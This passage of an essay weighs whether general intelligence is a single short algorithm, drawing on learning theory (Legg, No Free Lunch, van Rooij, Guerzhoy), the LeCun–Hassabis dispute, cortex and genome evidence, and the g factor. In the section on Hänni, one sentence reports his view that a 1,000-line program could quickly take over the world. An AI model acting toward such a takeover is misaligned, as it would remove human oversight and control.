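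This is the best mathematical argument against the claim that general intelligence is compact, but a million bits is only 125 kilobytes, far less than a typical phone photograph. A predictor could satisfy the theorem for a vast range of sequences and still be short by the standards of ordinary software.

A long predictor also need not have many parts, as Legg's own example shows. His predictor runs every program of up to n bits and predicts with one that has matched the data so far. Some programs stop printing, and the predictor can't determine which ones will print more. Legg therefore builds in the number of programs that print forever. The predictor waits until that many programs have printed enough digits and ignores the rest. This eventually gives the right answer, because the programs that stop won't have printed enough. The number takes about n bits to write down and accounts for nearly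 all of the predictor's length. The theorem therefore counts against a compact general algorithm but not against a single one, since the predictor is one short procedure plus one very long number.

Another of Legg's results weakens even the case against compactness. He proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program can print the first n digits in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that fits. By the hundredth digit, the 2ⁿ limit is more than 10³⁰ steps, so only sequences that take too long for people to compute in practice require a complicated predictor.

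The short predictor is too slow to be useful, however. After 50 digits it has about 2⁵¹ programs to run for 2⁵¹ steps each, or 5 × 10³⁰ steps in all. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 160,000 years to predict the next digit. A fast short predictor would fail on some sequences that are quick to generate, because the diagonal argument also works when time is limited. If a short predictor answers within a second, another short program can run it and output the opposite digit, which takes almost no extra time. That program takes about a second per digit to generate a sequence the predictor always gets wrong.

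Legg also found that mathematicians can't discover the most powerful predictors by proof. Suppose someone could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to a million. Then a short program could find that proof by going through all possible proofs in order, and print the predictor it describes. It would need to contain only the rules of the proof system and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. But by Legg's theorem the predictor has a complexity of about a million bits, so no short program can print it, and therefore no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of proof system, this limit appears at a complexity of around 1,000. An engineer might still build a predictor beyond the limit, but nobody could prove how general it was. Legg concludes that beyond some point, very general predictors have to be developed mainly by experiment.

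### No free lunch

David Wolpert's No Free Lunch theorem of 1996 implies that every learner has the same average accuracy on examples it hasn't seen, if all possible problems count equally in the average (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2023). When there are two possible answers, that average is 50%.

Suppose a shop is either open (1) or closed (0) on each of three days. There are eight possible patterns, from 000 to 111. Someone who sees the first two days has to predict the third. The rule "the third day will be like the second" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the opposite rule is right for the other four. Whatever happens on the first two days, two patterns fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so any prediction is right for one of them. Every rule, however clever, is therefore right for four of the eight patterns.

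Now suppose the shop is new and never closes once it opens. Then only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are possible. The first rule is right for three of these four patterns, and the opposite rule for only one. A learner can do better than chance only if its inductive bias, the assumptions it starts with, fits the problems it meets.

A collection of specialised methods is also right exactly half the time when all patterns count equally, so the theorem doesn't support the inference, which critics often make, that each kind of problem needs its own method. Whether a single general algorithm can work depends on whether one set of assumptions can fit many real problems.

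Goldblum and colleagues think a single algorithm can learn well across real-world problems. They note that Wolpert's average over all possible datasets consists almost entirely of random data, which have no regularities to learn. Fewer than one string in a million can be described by a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself. Real data are much more compressible. The researchers trained neural networks on a variety of datasets and used them to compress the correct answers. They counted the bits needed to describe the network, correct its mistakes and decode the result. For most datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to store the answers directly.

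Goldblum and colleagues also took networks designed to recognise images and gave them tables of data about airline delays and clicks, with each entry turned into a pixel. Unlike in a photograph, the positions of the pixels meant nothing, but the networks still learned solutions simple enough for the researchers to prove limits on how often they would be wrong about new cases. In other experiments, GPT-3 preferred simple number sequences to complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random settings. The researchers conclude that one learner with a flexible range of hypotheses and a preference for simple ones can serve many domains.

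The researchers' evidence comes from datasets that people collected because they expected to find something in them, so it can't show that most problems are simple. This isn't a serious weakness, because people want AGI to solve problems like the ones in these datasets. A more important limitation is that a network can learn something from a table of airline delays without learning as much as a method designed for tables might. The researchers also used similar learning methods for airline delays and photographs, but each network learned its own procedure, and one trained on airline delays can't recognise photographs. A shared preference for simplicity therefore supports the idea of one general learning method much more than the idea that all thinking follows one procedure.

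### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Some problems have solutions that no computer could find in a reasonable time. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is such a problem. It imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. She has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that responds as a person might slightly more often than random choice would. If five out of a hundred possible responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program has to beat that by some margin. This seems a very modest goal, so a proof that she can't reach it would be striking.

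The proof compares her task with another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples, each labeled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved a result that implies there is no quick way to do this, given standard assumptions in computer science. Under those assumptions, Dr. Ingenia can't have a quick method that works on any data, because anyone could use it to tell the two cases apart by giving it the examples and testing the resulting program on new ones.

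Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that no single method works on all data, but objects that Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on human behaviour, which is highly structured. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, reflects the rules of chess. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues allows the examples to come from almost any source that a computer can sample quickly, and they did not show that human behaviour is one of the hard sources.

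Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have learned to do. A similar substitution would show that computers can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which is a trivial task.

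A defender could reply that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include some of the hard cases. Guerzhoy gives the example of a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key. No program could learn to predict these messages without the key, but neither could another person, so failing to predict them hardly makes a program less human-like. People also have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and the intermediate steps might make their behaviour easier to learn.

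Guerzhoy's objection is convincing. He claims only that the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. A summary of a talk by Iris van Rooij in Neerlandistiek (2024) gives a more cautious version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is intractable "without additional assumptions on the class of models". That is much weaker than the claim that human-level AI is intractable, because every practical learner makes assumptions. The theorem also covers only systems that learn from examples of human behaviour, whereas AlphaZero, for instance, learned Go by playing against itself.

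### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether these limits mean that general intelligence doesn't exist. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He gave the example of chess, saying "we suck at it" because playing well requires exploring a huge tree of possible moves and human memory is too small for that.

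Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the No Free Lunch theorems, every finite system must specialise to some degree. But he thought that brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines, whose architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess.

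Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is false. Putnam's argument shows that no computable learner can learn everything computable, even with unlimited time, memory and data. A universal Turing machine can run any program it is given, but that doesn't enable it to find the right program for a new problem. Hassabis seems to make the mistake that Kenny Easwaran suspected, of confusing human abilities with those of Turing's machine. He could make a weaker claim, since Legg's short predictor learns every sequence that people could compute in practice. But that predictor can take 160,000 years to predict a digit, so it doesn't explain how brains work.

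LeCun is right that people can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible tasks. Even ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers, and so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible rules that assign yes or no to each combination. But nearly all of these rules are random tables with no pattern, which no person or computer could learn except by memorising them. People's failure to learn them is therefore little evidence that human intelligence is specialised.

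Chess is a better example for LeCun, because computers exploit its structure much better than people do. But people wrote the chess programs, so whether humans are "bad at chess" depends on whether one counts what they can do with tools they have built, and no theorem can settle that. Much of the disagreement is about what "general" means. LeCun measures people against every possible task, or against the best machine for each one, while Hassabis is impressed by how much people can do beyond what they evolved for.

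Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, proved some of these limits, but they don't seem to have discouraged him. In the same month as the dispute, he said that a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028.

### Replacing AGI with adaptability

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors developed his view in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They would replace AGI with the goal of "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks rather than by a growing checklist of skills.

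One argument Goldfeder and colleagues make against generality is that a system with finite energy can't prepare for infinitely many tasks, because the energy available for each would approach zero. This assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy. But one short procedure, such as the school method of multiplication, can cover infinitely many problems. Goldfeder and colleagues recognise that learning one task can help with others that share its structure. But they point out that training one network on several tasks can also make it worse at some of them, if the tasks compete for the network's capacity or push its settings in different directions. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks.

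They also cite results showing that planning is intractable in the worst case, and infer that there is no reason to expect broad generality to take little computation. The inference is fair, but the worst cases may be rare among the problems people want to solve, as Guerzhoy pointed out about learning.

Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. They doubt that an AI that could both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins, unless it contained a part specialised for them. This is plausible if both systems have the same resources, but it concerns which system is best at one task, not whether a general system can exist. People are much worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes, yet they built AlphaFold, and a general AI could also build specialised systems.

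The new goal also requires a great deal of generality. A system that could learn to outdo people at everything they do would count as AGI by most current definitions. The No Free Lunch theorems apply to this goal too, since no learner learns faster than any other when all possible tasks count equally. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting tasks outside the human range only if they are useful, although they leave open what makes a task useful. AGI researchers can restrict their definitions in the same way, and many already do.

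Adaptability is still reasonable to measure, and a good test would be a 10,001st job that a bundle of specialists in the first 10,000 can't do. But the test wouldn't settle whether one algorithm does the adapting. Goldfeder and colleagues expect adaptation to require a variety of models, partly because they regard the brain as a "system of systems". They may be right, but the No Free Lunch theorems don't show that they are.

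### General with respect to which tasks?

If no system is general across all tasks, then "general" has to mean general across some of them. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) defines this formally. Under this definition, whether a system counts as AGI depends on which tasks are included, how likely each task is, how performance is scored, and how much time, memory and other resources the system may use. Majumdar holds that the claim that a system "is AGI" is neither true nor false unless these are specified.

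Suppose an agent does better at one task than at another, and the standard for generality lies between its two scores. The agent meets the standard if only the first task comes up and fails it if only the second does. So the same agent can be general with respect to one set of tasks and not another.

Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, because a small change in the mix of tasks can destroy it. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail on 5% of tasks. If the mix changes so that a task the agent can't do comes up 6% of the time, the agent no longer qualifies. Majumdar calls the necessary changes "arbitrarily small", but the proof needs a change larger than the failure rate the definition allows, which is 5% in this example. An agent that rarely fails therefore has some protection against changes in its tasks.

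Comparisons between systems do depend on which tasks one counts and how one weights them, but this is a fairly minor problem. Strength also depends on which feats one counts, but Mike Tyson is stronger than Scott Alexander's grandmother by any sensible choice. If one system outperforms another on every task that anyone cares about, the weighting doesn't matter much. It matters when each system is better at different things, as with humans and desert ants. The definitions from OpenAI and from Hendrycks and colleagues already restrict which tasks count, so neither requires generality across everything computable.

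One of Majumdar's conditions is more relevant to the single-algorithm thesis. Practice on some tasks must improve the system's performance on new ones, a requirement meant to exclude a set of independent skills. It would exclude the bundle of 10,000 specialists, since training the chess program doesn't improve the translator. But a system with several learning methods could meet the condition if each method carries over to some of the other tasks.

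### From limits to many algorithms

Some people conclude from limits like these that general intelligence must be a long list of special methods. Some of the regularities a solver can exploit, such as the laws of probability, occur in nearly every problem, while others occur in only one kind. For instance, turning a picture of a cat upside down still leaves a picture of a cat, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. A solver that relied only on the common regularities would be slow, and no algorithm can exploit every regularity in every problem in a reasonable time. So a fast general intelligence might consist of thousands of algorithms for particular regularities and have no simple core.

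The history of algorithms offers some support, since faster algorithms are often more complicated. The school method for multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) fits in a few lines. Since 1969 mathematicians have found methods that need fewer steps for very large matrices, and the best of them are extremely complicated.

The mathematics shows that a fast solver needs assumptions that fit its problems, but not whether those assumptions are a thousand unrelated facts or a few that apply widely. One way to find out is to see how widely an improvement to a system helps. Improving a single general method should help with everything, while improving one of many narrow methods should help only with its own kind of problem. This test isn't decisive, because a single method also needs specific knowledge. Memorising chess openings doesn't make someone better at Go, even if the brain uses one general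 method for both.

Kaarel Hänni raises a more fundamental objection in *general intelligence is not that definite*. In short, Hänni argues that a thinker finds good components for thinking and puts them to use, and that there is no end to the components worth finding. People invented words, writing, textbooks and the scientific method, and then used them to think about everything else. Mathematicians never run out of new concepts, and each useful one changes how they think. Hänni compares the search for a complete understanding of problem-solving to a search for one grand theorem that would finish mathematics, or for the ultimate technology.

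On this view, it is a mistake to think of a mind as an approximation to AIXI, which Hänni says is like thinking of a human mathematician as an approximation to a search through all possible proofs. The description leaves out the many ideas that the mathematician uses to succeed. Hänni also doubts that a system that only adds new content to a fixed structure could do impressive mathematics while people still understood how it worked. It would either get almost nowhere with any realistic amount of computing or develop new ways of thinking that its designers didn't understand.

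This is a strong argument against a final theory of thinking, but it doesn't rule out a short program for thinking. Hänni is "pretty sure" that some program of 1,000 lines, running on a laptop with internet access, could start a process that would fairly quickly take over the world. Specifying something is much easier than understanding it. For example, the usual axioms of set theory fit on a page but have infinitely many consequences. Hänni also admits in a footnote that there is "a unity to being good at things", which is hard to explain if thinking is endlessly varied.

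A defender of the single-algorithm thesis can accept the long list of special methods and reply that general intelligence is still one algorithm if that algorithm generates all the others. Legg's short predictor is a crude example, because it tries out programs and keeps those that fit. Soar is a more practical example, because its fixed cycle turns the results of past searches into new rules.

Hänni anticipates this reply and thinks it only moves the problem to the generator, which also keeps changing. The ability to find new ways of thinking isn't separate from ordinary thinking, because people use the concepts they already have to invent better ones. For example, learning linear algebra gives a mathematician more facts and also changes how they search for new ideas.

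In one sense this doesn't matter, because a program can rewrite almost everything it uses while the machine underneath keeps following the same rules. But then those rules explain very little about how the system solves any particular problem. The reply therefore succeeds only if the original generator continues to do a large share of the problem-solving. If methods the system has acquired gradually take over most of it, the thesis correctly describes how the system began to learn but no longer describes how it thinks.

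## Does the human brain run one general learning method?

People learn chess, linear algebra and driving without having evolved for any of them in particular, so the brain must have at least one way of learning new procedures. A single learning method could produce quite different procedures for chess and for driving, just as AlphaZero used one method to train separate networks for chess, shogi and Go.

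### One circuit, repeated

The search for a general learning method in the brain has concentrated on the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that is important for perception, language and planning and has a similar layered structure almost everywhere. In the 1950s Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University, discovered that neurons in the touch area of a cat's cortex form vertical columns. In 1978 he proposed that columns do much the same thing throughout the neocortex. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* quotes his summary that there is "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, the visual cortex handles vision because it receives signals from the eyes, not because evolution gave it a special procedure for seeing.

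Jeff Hawkins, a brain researcher who earlier designed the PalmPilot, made the proposal famous in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*. According to Hawkins, Mountcastle concluded that all cortical regions perform a common algorithm. Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only that the columns have a similar processing function. The objection is fair, because columns could work similarly without following the same steps. Mountcastle also left open what the common function is. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean observed in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still didn't agree on whether a standard cortical circuit exists.

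### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested how much a piece of cortex depends on its input by connecting it to the wrong sense. They used ferrets because much of a ferret's brain wiring develops after birth. Normally, fibres from the eye run to a relay in the thalamus, deep in the brain, which sends signals to the visual cortex. A different relay in the thalamus serves the auditory cortex. One day after birth, the researchers destroyed the superior colliculus, another place where fibres from the eye normally end, and cut off the auditory relay's usual input. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory relay, which was still connected to the auditory cortex, so that cortex now received signals from the eyes.

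In a normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that prefer the same angle sit together in patches, and patches for different angles meet at a point, like the blades of a pinwheel. Once the rewired ferrets were adults, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, showed striped patterns to four of them and found the same arrangement in their auditory cortex. Individual cells there distinguished angles as sharply as cells in the visual cortex of normal ferrets. The connections within the cortex had also changed. Tracer dye injected into normal auditory cortex revealed about four patches of connected cells, but in rewired auditory cortex it revealed about twelve, as in visual cortex.

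However, the map of angles was cruder than normal. It had about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in visual cortex, and its patches were larger and less regularly spaced.

It was also unclear what the animals would experience. According to Georgia State University, scientists had expected activity in the auditory cortex always to produce a sensation of sound, much as pressing on a closed eyelid produces flashes of light. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes a follow-up experiment that suggested otherwise. Sur's group rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animals to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. The ferrets responded to lights that reached only the rewired side as lights, even after the researchers destroyed the normal visual relay on that side. When the researchers also destroyed the rewired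 auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped detecting these lights but could still detect sounds. Rewired ferrets could also tell fine stripes from coarse ones, though their vision was less sharp than normal.

These experiments are good evidence that the auditory cortex doesn't contain a fixed procedure for hearing. The researchers changed only its input, and it developed a map of angles that no normal auditory cortex has. We would expect this if the two areas learn in the same way.

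But the two areas were already similar. Both are primary sensory areas, the first parts of the cortex to receive signals from a sense organ. In *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, a companion to their article, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean note that nobody had reported doing the same with a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning. They also point out that the surgery relied on the fibres finding their own way by chemical signals that the visual and auditory areas share.

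Makin and Krakauer go further and deny that the auditory cortex acquired a new function. The ferrets in the follow-up had to detect a light, which doesn't require a map of angles, and the auditory cortex already detects signals. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* shows that some auditory cortex cells respond to visual stimuli even without surgery. But this interpretation partly supports Mountcastle, because Makin and Krakauer agree with Sur's group that the primary sensory areas may perform similar operations whichever sense supplies the input. That is Mountcastle's proposal restricted to a few areas.

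Brain damage tests whether the rest of the cortex is equally flexible. Makin and Krakauer report that most babies who have strokes are left with lifelong impairments. If any part of the cortex could learn any task, these babies should recover well, because healthy cortex could learn the damaged part's tasks. Some children who lose the language areas on the left side of the brain do learn to speak normally, but they use the matching areas on the right, which are also involved in language in healthy people.

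Blind people are a more difficult case. Their visual cortex responds when they read Braille, and in one experiment magnetic pulses at the back of the head doubled their reading errors. Makin and Krakauer doubt that the visual cortex had taken over touch, because pulses there disrupted reading more than pulses over the area that normally handles touch. They think blindness strengthens connections that sighted people also have.

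Poor recovery from a stroke doesn't rule out a common learning method, because healthy cortex may lack the connections it would need to take over the lost function. AlphaZero couldn't learn Go either without the board position as input. But the evidence counts against the popular idea that any patch of cortex can learn to do anything.

### How much design fits in the genome?

The physicist Michael Nielsen approaches the question from genetics in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, the appendix to his textbook on neural networks, available on LibreTexts. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them. If each connection takes ten numbers to describe, fully describing the brain takes about 70 quadrillion bits. The human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four chemical "letters" and so carries two bits, for a total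 of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is too little to list the brain's connections, so the genome must specify general principles by which a brain grows and learns.

Nielsen then estimates how much of this design is specifically human. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nobody knows how many of these differences affect the brain, so he assumes half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, about thirty times the length of the King James Bible. The description of all the connections is about half a billion times longer. Nielsen suggests that one person might never understand 125 million bits of information, but that a group could.

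The estimate could be far too high, as Nielsen says, because many of the differences may concern minor details. It could also be too low if chimpanzees share the most important parts of human intelligence, because those parts would lie outside the 125 million bits and the limit would be closer to the full 6 billion. Nielsen guesses that chimpanzees don't share them, but he doesn't claim to have much evidence. The genome also needs a living cell to read it, so its length depends on the cell, as a program's length depends on the machine that runs it.

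Even if Nielsen's figure is right, it leaves room for a very complicated algorithm. Choi estimates that the school method of multiplication takes about 800 bits to write down, so 125 million bits could hold more than 150,000 unrelated procedures of that length, or the company's 10,000 specialists from earlier at 12,500 bits each. The argument shows that the brain doesn't inherit a detailed circuit for every skill, but what it does inherit could still be complicated or of many kinds.

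The limit also applies only to what people are born with. They learn concepts and tricks later, so an adult's way of thinking could take far more than 125 million bits to describe.

Nielsen favours a simple algorithm, mainly because he thinks optimists discover more than pessimists. This is a reasonable way to choose a research project, but it isn't evidence about the brain. He also mentions that the motions of planets, comets and tides looked unrelated until Newton explained them with one law. That is a good reason not to infer a complicated cause from complicated behaviour, though many biological systems, such as the immune system, turned out to be as complicated as they looked.

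### Many building blocks

Marcus, Marblestone and Dean think the cortex contains a variety of circuits for different elementary computations. Their candidates include recognising patterns, keeping information in mind, putting events in order, choosing between actions and directing information from one area to another. One of the most important is variable binding, attaching a particular value to a general role. To understand "the dog chased the cat", a listener has to attach "dog" to the role of chaser and "cat" to the role of the one chased. The same mechanism must work if the animals swap roles or the sentence is about two people the listener has never heard of. Neuroscientists have proposed several quite different ways in which neurons might do this, and Marcus and colleagues don't claim to know which is right.

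They support their view with differences between cortical areas. Cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the small bumps where they receive signals, as cells in the primary visual areas. The most common kinds of inhibitory cell also differ between the two areas. Most excitatory connections in the cortex get weaker when signals arrive in quick succession, but some in the frontal cortex get stronger, which may help the brain hold information in mind. In the motor cortex, the local wiring runs mainly from the upper layers to the lower ones, while sensory areas have prominent connections in the opposite direction.

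More recent research has found both common features and differences across the cortex. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues compared over a million cell nuclei from eight areas of the human cortex. The same broad classes of cell appeared in all eight, but in different proportions, and the primary visual cortex was especially distinctive. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. Its researchers found that cells with similar responses tend to connect to each other, both within and between visual areas. This is some evidence for a general wiring rule, but it comes from one mouse and only from visual areas.

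None of these differences proves that areas of the cortex learn by different methods. An engineer can use one training method on networks with different sizes and layouts, and evolution could likewise have adjusted the areas for different jobs without changing how they learn. But areas that look alike under a microscope could compute different things, since small differences in their connections might matter a lot.

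The building blocks are also weaker evidence against a general method than they first appear. Marcus and colleagues compare them to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. Programs for very different jobs use the same instructions for adding, comparing and moving data. They also describe some of their candidate building blocks, such as adjusting the strength of signals, as common to many cortical areas. Their view resembles Simon and Newell's idea that different kinds of thinking share a set of elementary processes, and is quite different from the idea that the brain has a separate mechanism for each task.

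### Learning outside the cortex

Even a uniform cortex would be only part of the brain. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back that helps coordinate movement. The basal ganglia, a group of structures below the cortex, help select actions, and the hippocampus stores memories of events.

The clearest evidence that these structures learn differently comes from a patient known as H.M. In 1953 a surgeon removed most of his hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form any new lasting memories of events. But when the psychologist Brenda Milner had him practice tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he improved over several days, even though he didn't remember having done it before. So people have at least two ways of learning, and one can survive the loss of the other.

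In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that the brain learns in three main ways: the cerebellum learns by correcting errors, the basal ganglia from rewards, and the cortex from regularities in its input. The division is probably too neat, since all three structures work together on most tasks. But if it is even roughly right, the brain has more than one general learning method, though perhaps only a few. A few general methods would be enough for some arguments about AI, such as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes's forecast of AI that learns as the brain does.

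### Specialised modules

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that the mind is highly specialised. They compare it to a Swiss army knife, which has separate tools for separate jobs. Natural selection favoured people who could solve particular problems, such as choosing a mate, avoiding poisonous food and detecting cheats. A learner with no built-in knowledge of these problems would have too many possibilities to consider, so Cosmides and Tooby think evolution produced a special mechanism for each.

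Well-known evidence against a single general method comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Usually fewer than a quarter of people get this right. But if the rule is "anyone drinking beer must be an adult" and the cards represent a beer drinker, a cola drinker, an adult and a child, about three quarters correctly check the beer drinker and the child. The two puzzles have the same logical form, so people should find them equally easy if they use a single general procedure for logical reasoning.

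Cosmides found a similar improvement with invented customs from imaginary cultures, so familiarity with drinking laws is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better objection is that people are checking whether a claim is true in one puzzle and whether someone has broken a rule in the other. They may find the second task clearer for reasons unrelated to cheating. People who study logic also learn to solve the version with letters and numbers, so even if there is a special mechanism for detecting cheats, they must also have other ways of reasoning.

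LibreTexts gives two further pieces of evidence for modules. Every known culture has certain behaviours, such as music, dance and swearing, and many abilities depend on similar parts of the brain in different people. The second fact doesn't prove that these modules are inherited, because learning can also give a part of the brain the same job in different people. For example, part of the visual cortex responds strongly to written words, and it is in nearly the same place in readers of English and Chinese. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until much more recently, so evolution can't have created an area for it. The area must acquire its speciality through learning, presumably because its existing connections to vision and language suit the job.

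### The general factor

The case for one mental capacity also rests on test scores. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across almost all mental tests, which they summarise with a general factor called g.

Suppose many people take three tests, and their scores have these correlations:

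| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The simplest model assumes that one factor accounts for all three correlations. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. To find the loading for vocabulary, one multiplies its correlations with the other two tests, divides by the correlation between those two, and takes the square root:

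```
√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8
```

The same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, so here g accounts for 64%, 49% and 36%, or about half on average. In real sets of tests, the average is often 40% to 50%.

With only three tests, the model nearly always fits. Ten tests have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so the model can fail. In practice, psychologists need additional factors for groups of similar tests, but a large general factor nearly always remains.

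It is tempting to conclude that people have a single mental capacity that all the tests measure. Suppose, however, that the mind contains four processes, A, B, C and D, and that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each process varies equally from person to person, and a person's score on each test is the sum of three of them:

- Test 1: A + B + C
- Test 2: A + B + D
- Test 3: A + C + D
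- Test 4: B + C + D

Any two tests share two of their three processes, so their scores correlate at 2/3. The formula gives every test a loading of √(2/3), or about 0.82, and a single factor fits all six correlations perfectly. Yet the processes are independent, and none contributes to all four tests. The best estimate of a person's g from these scores is just the total of A, B, C and D. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point in 1916, using dice to generate artificial test scores.

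### Rival explanations of g

Psychologists who think g reflects one capacity have proposed several candidates for that capacity. Arthur Jensen, for example, emphasised how quickly and efficiently the brain processes information. People with higher g tend to react faster on simple tasks, but the correlation is modest.

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues published the mutualism model, in which abilities are correlated because they help each other grow, not because they share a common capacity. For example, a child with a good vocabulary understands arithmetic lessons better, and arithmetic teaches her new words. In a simple version with two abilities, each one eventually equals its own potential plus half the level of the other. If both potentials are 3, both abilities reach 6. If the potential for arithmetic rises to 6, arithmetic reaches 10 and vocabulary reaches 8, even though the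 potential for vocabulary is still 3. If the two potentials vary equally but are uncorrelated, the abilities still end up with a correlation of 0.8.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's 2016 process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's example. Each test uses some specialised processes and some general ones, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind. The general processes are used in many tests and act as bottlenecks, so someone who loses track of the question halfway through will get it wrong however good she is at imagining shapes. This explains why tests of abstract reasoning, which make heavy demands on attention and memory, are among the best measures of g. In this theory, g is a summary of performance and not something in the brain that causes it.

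All three explanations can produce the same table of correlations, so we need other evidence to decide between them. In 2017 Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested 785 adolescents and young adults twice. Those who began with better vocabulary improved more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. But people who practise memory tasks for weeks usually improve very little at reasoning, which is a problem for a simple version of mutualism. It is also a problem for process overlap theory if the practice improves a general process and not just skill at those tasks. The explanations are compatible, and each may account for part of g.

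### General intelligence in animals

Studies of other animals can help show whether g, the general factor in test scores, is a product of schooling or of tests that people designed for each other. In a 2017 review, Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik found that studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but cautioned that a general factor in animals' test scores might have other causes, especially in primates. In one of the best-known studies, published in 2003, Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including navigating a maze and telling odours apart. A single factor accounted for 38% of the variation in the mice's performance.

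A less encouraging result came in 2020, when Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities and found an average of only 0.185. The true figure may be higher, because animal tests are often short and unreliable, which lowers correlations. But an animal that is calm or hungry may also do better on every task that offers food, which would raise the correlations.

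Burkart and colleagues distinguish primary modules, which develop automatically and have fixed content, from secondary modules, which animals acquire by learning a skill until it becomes automatic. Reading is a human example of a secondary module. They think the minds of humans and other vertebrates contain both kinds, in proportions that vary between species. This is a plausible compromise between a mind made up of specialised modules and a single general learner, since general intelligence can produce specialised skills.

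### Why g doesn't identify an algorithm

Even if g reflects a single capacity, that capacity need not be an algorithm. Suppose a hundred laptops have processors of different speeds, and each runs the same chess program, photo editor and weather simulation. The laptops that do best at one job within a time limit will tend to do best at the others, so their scores will have a large general factor. That factor has a single cause, processor speed, but the three programs may have no code in common. Likewise, the general factor in AI models' benchmark scores need not reflect a single algorithm.

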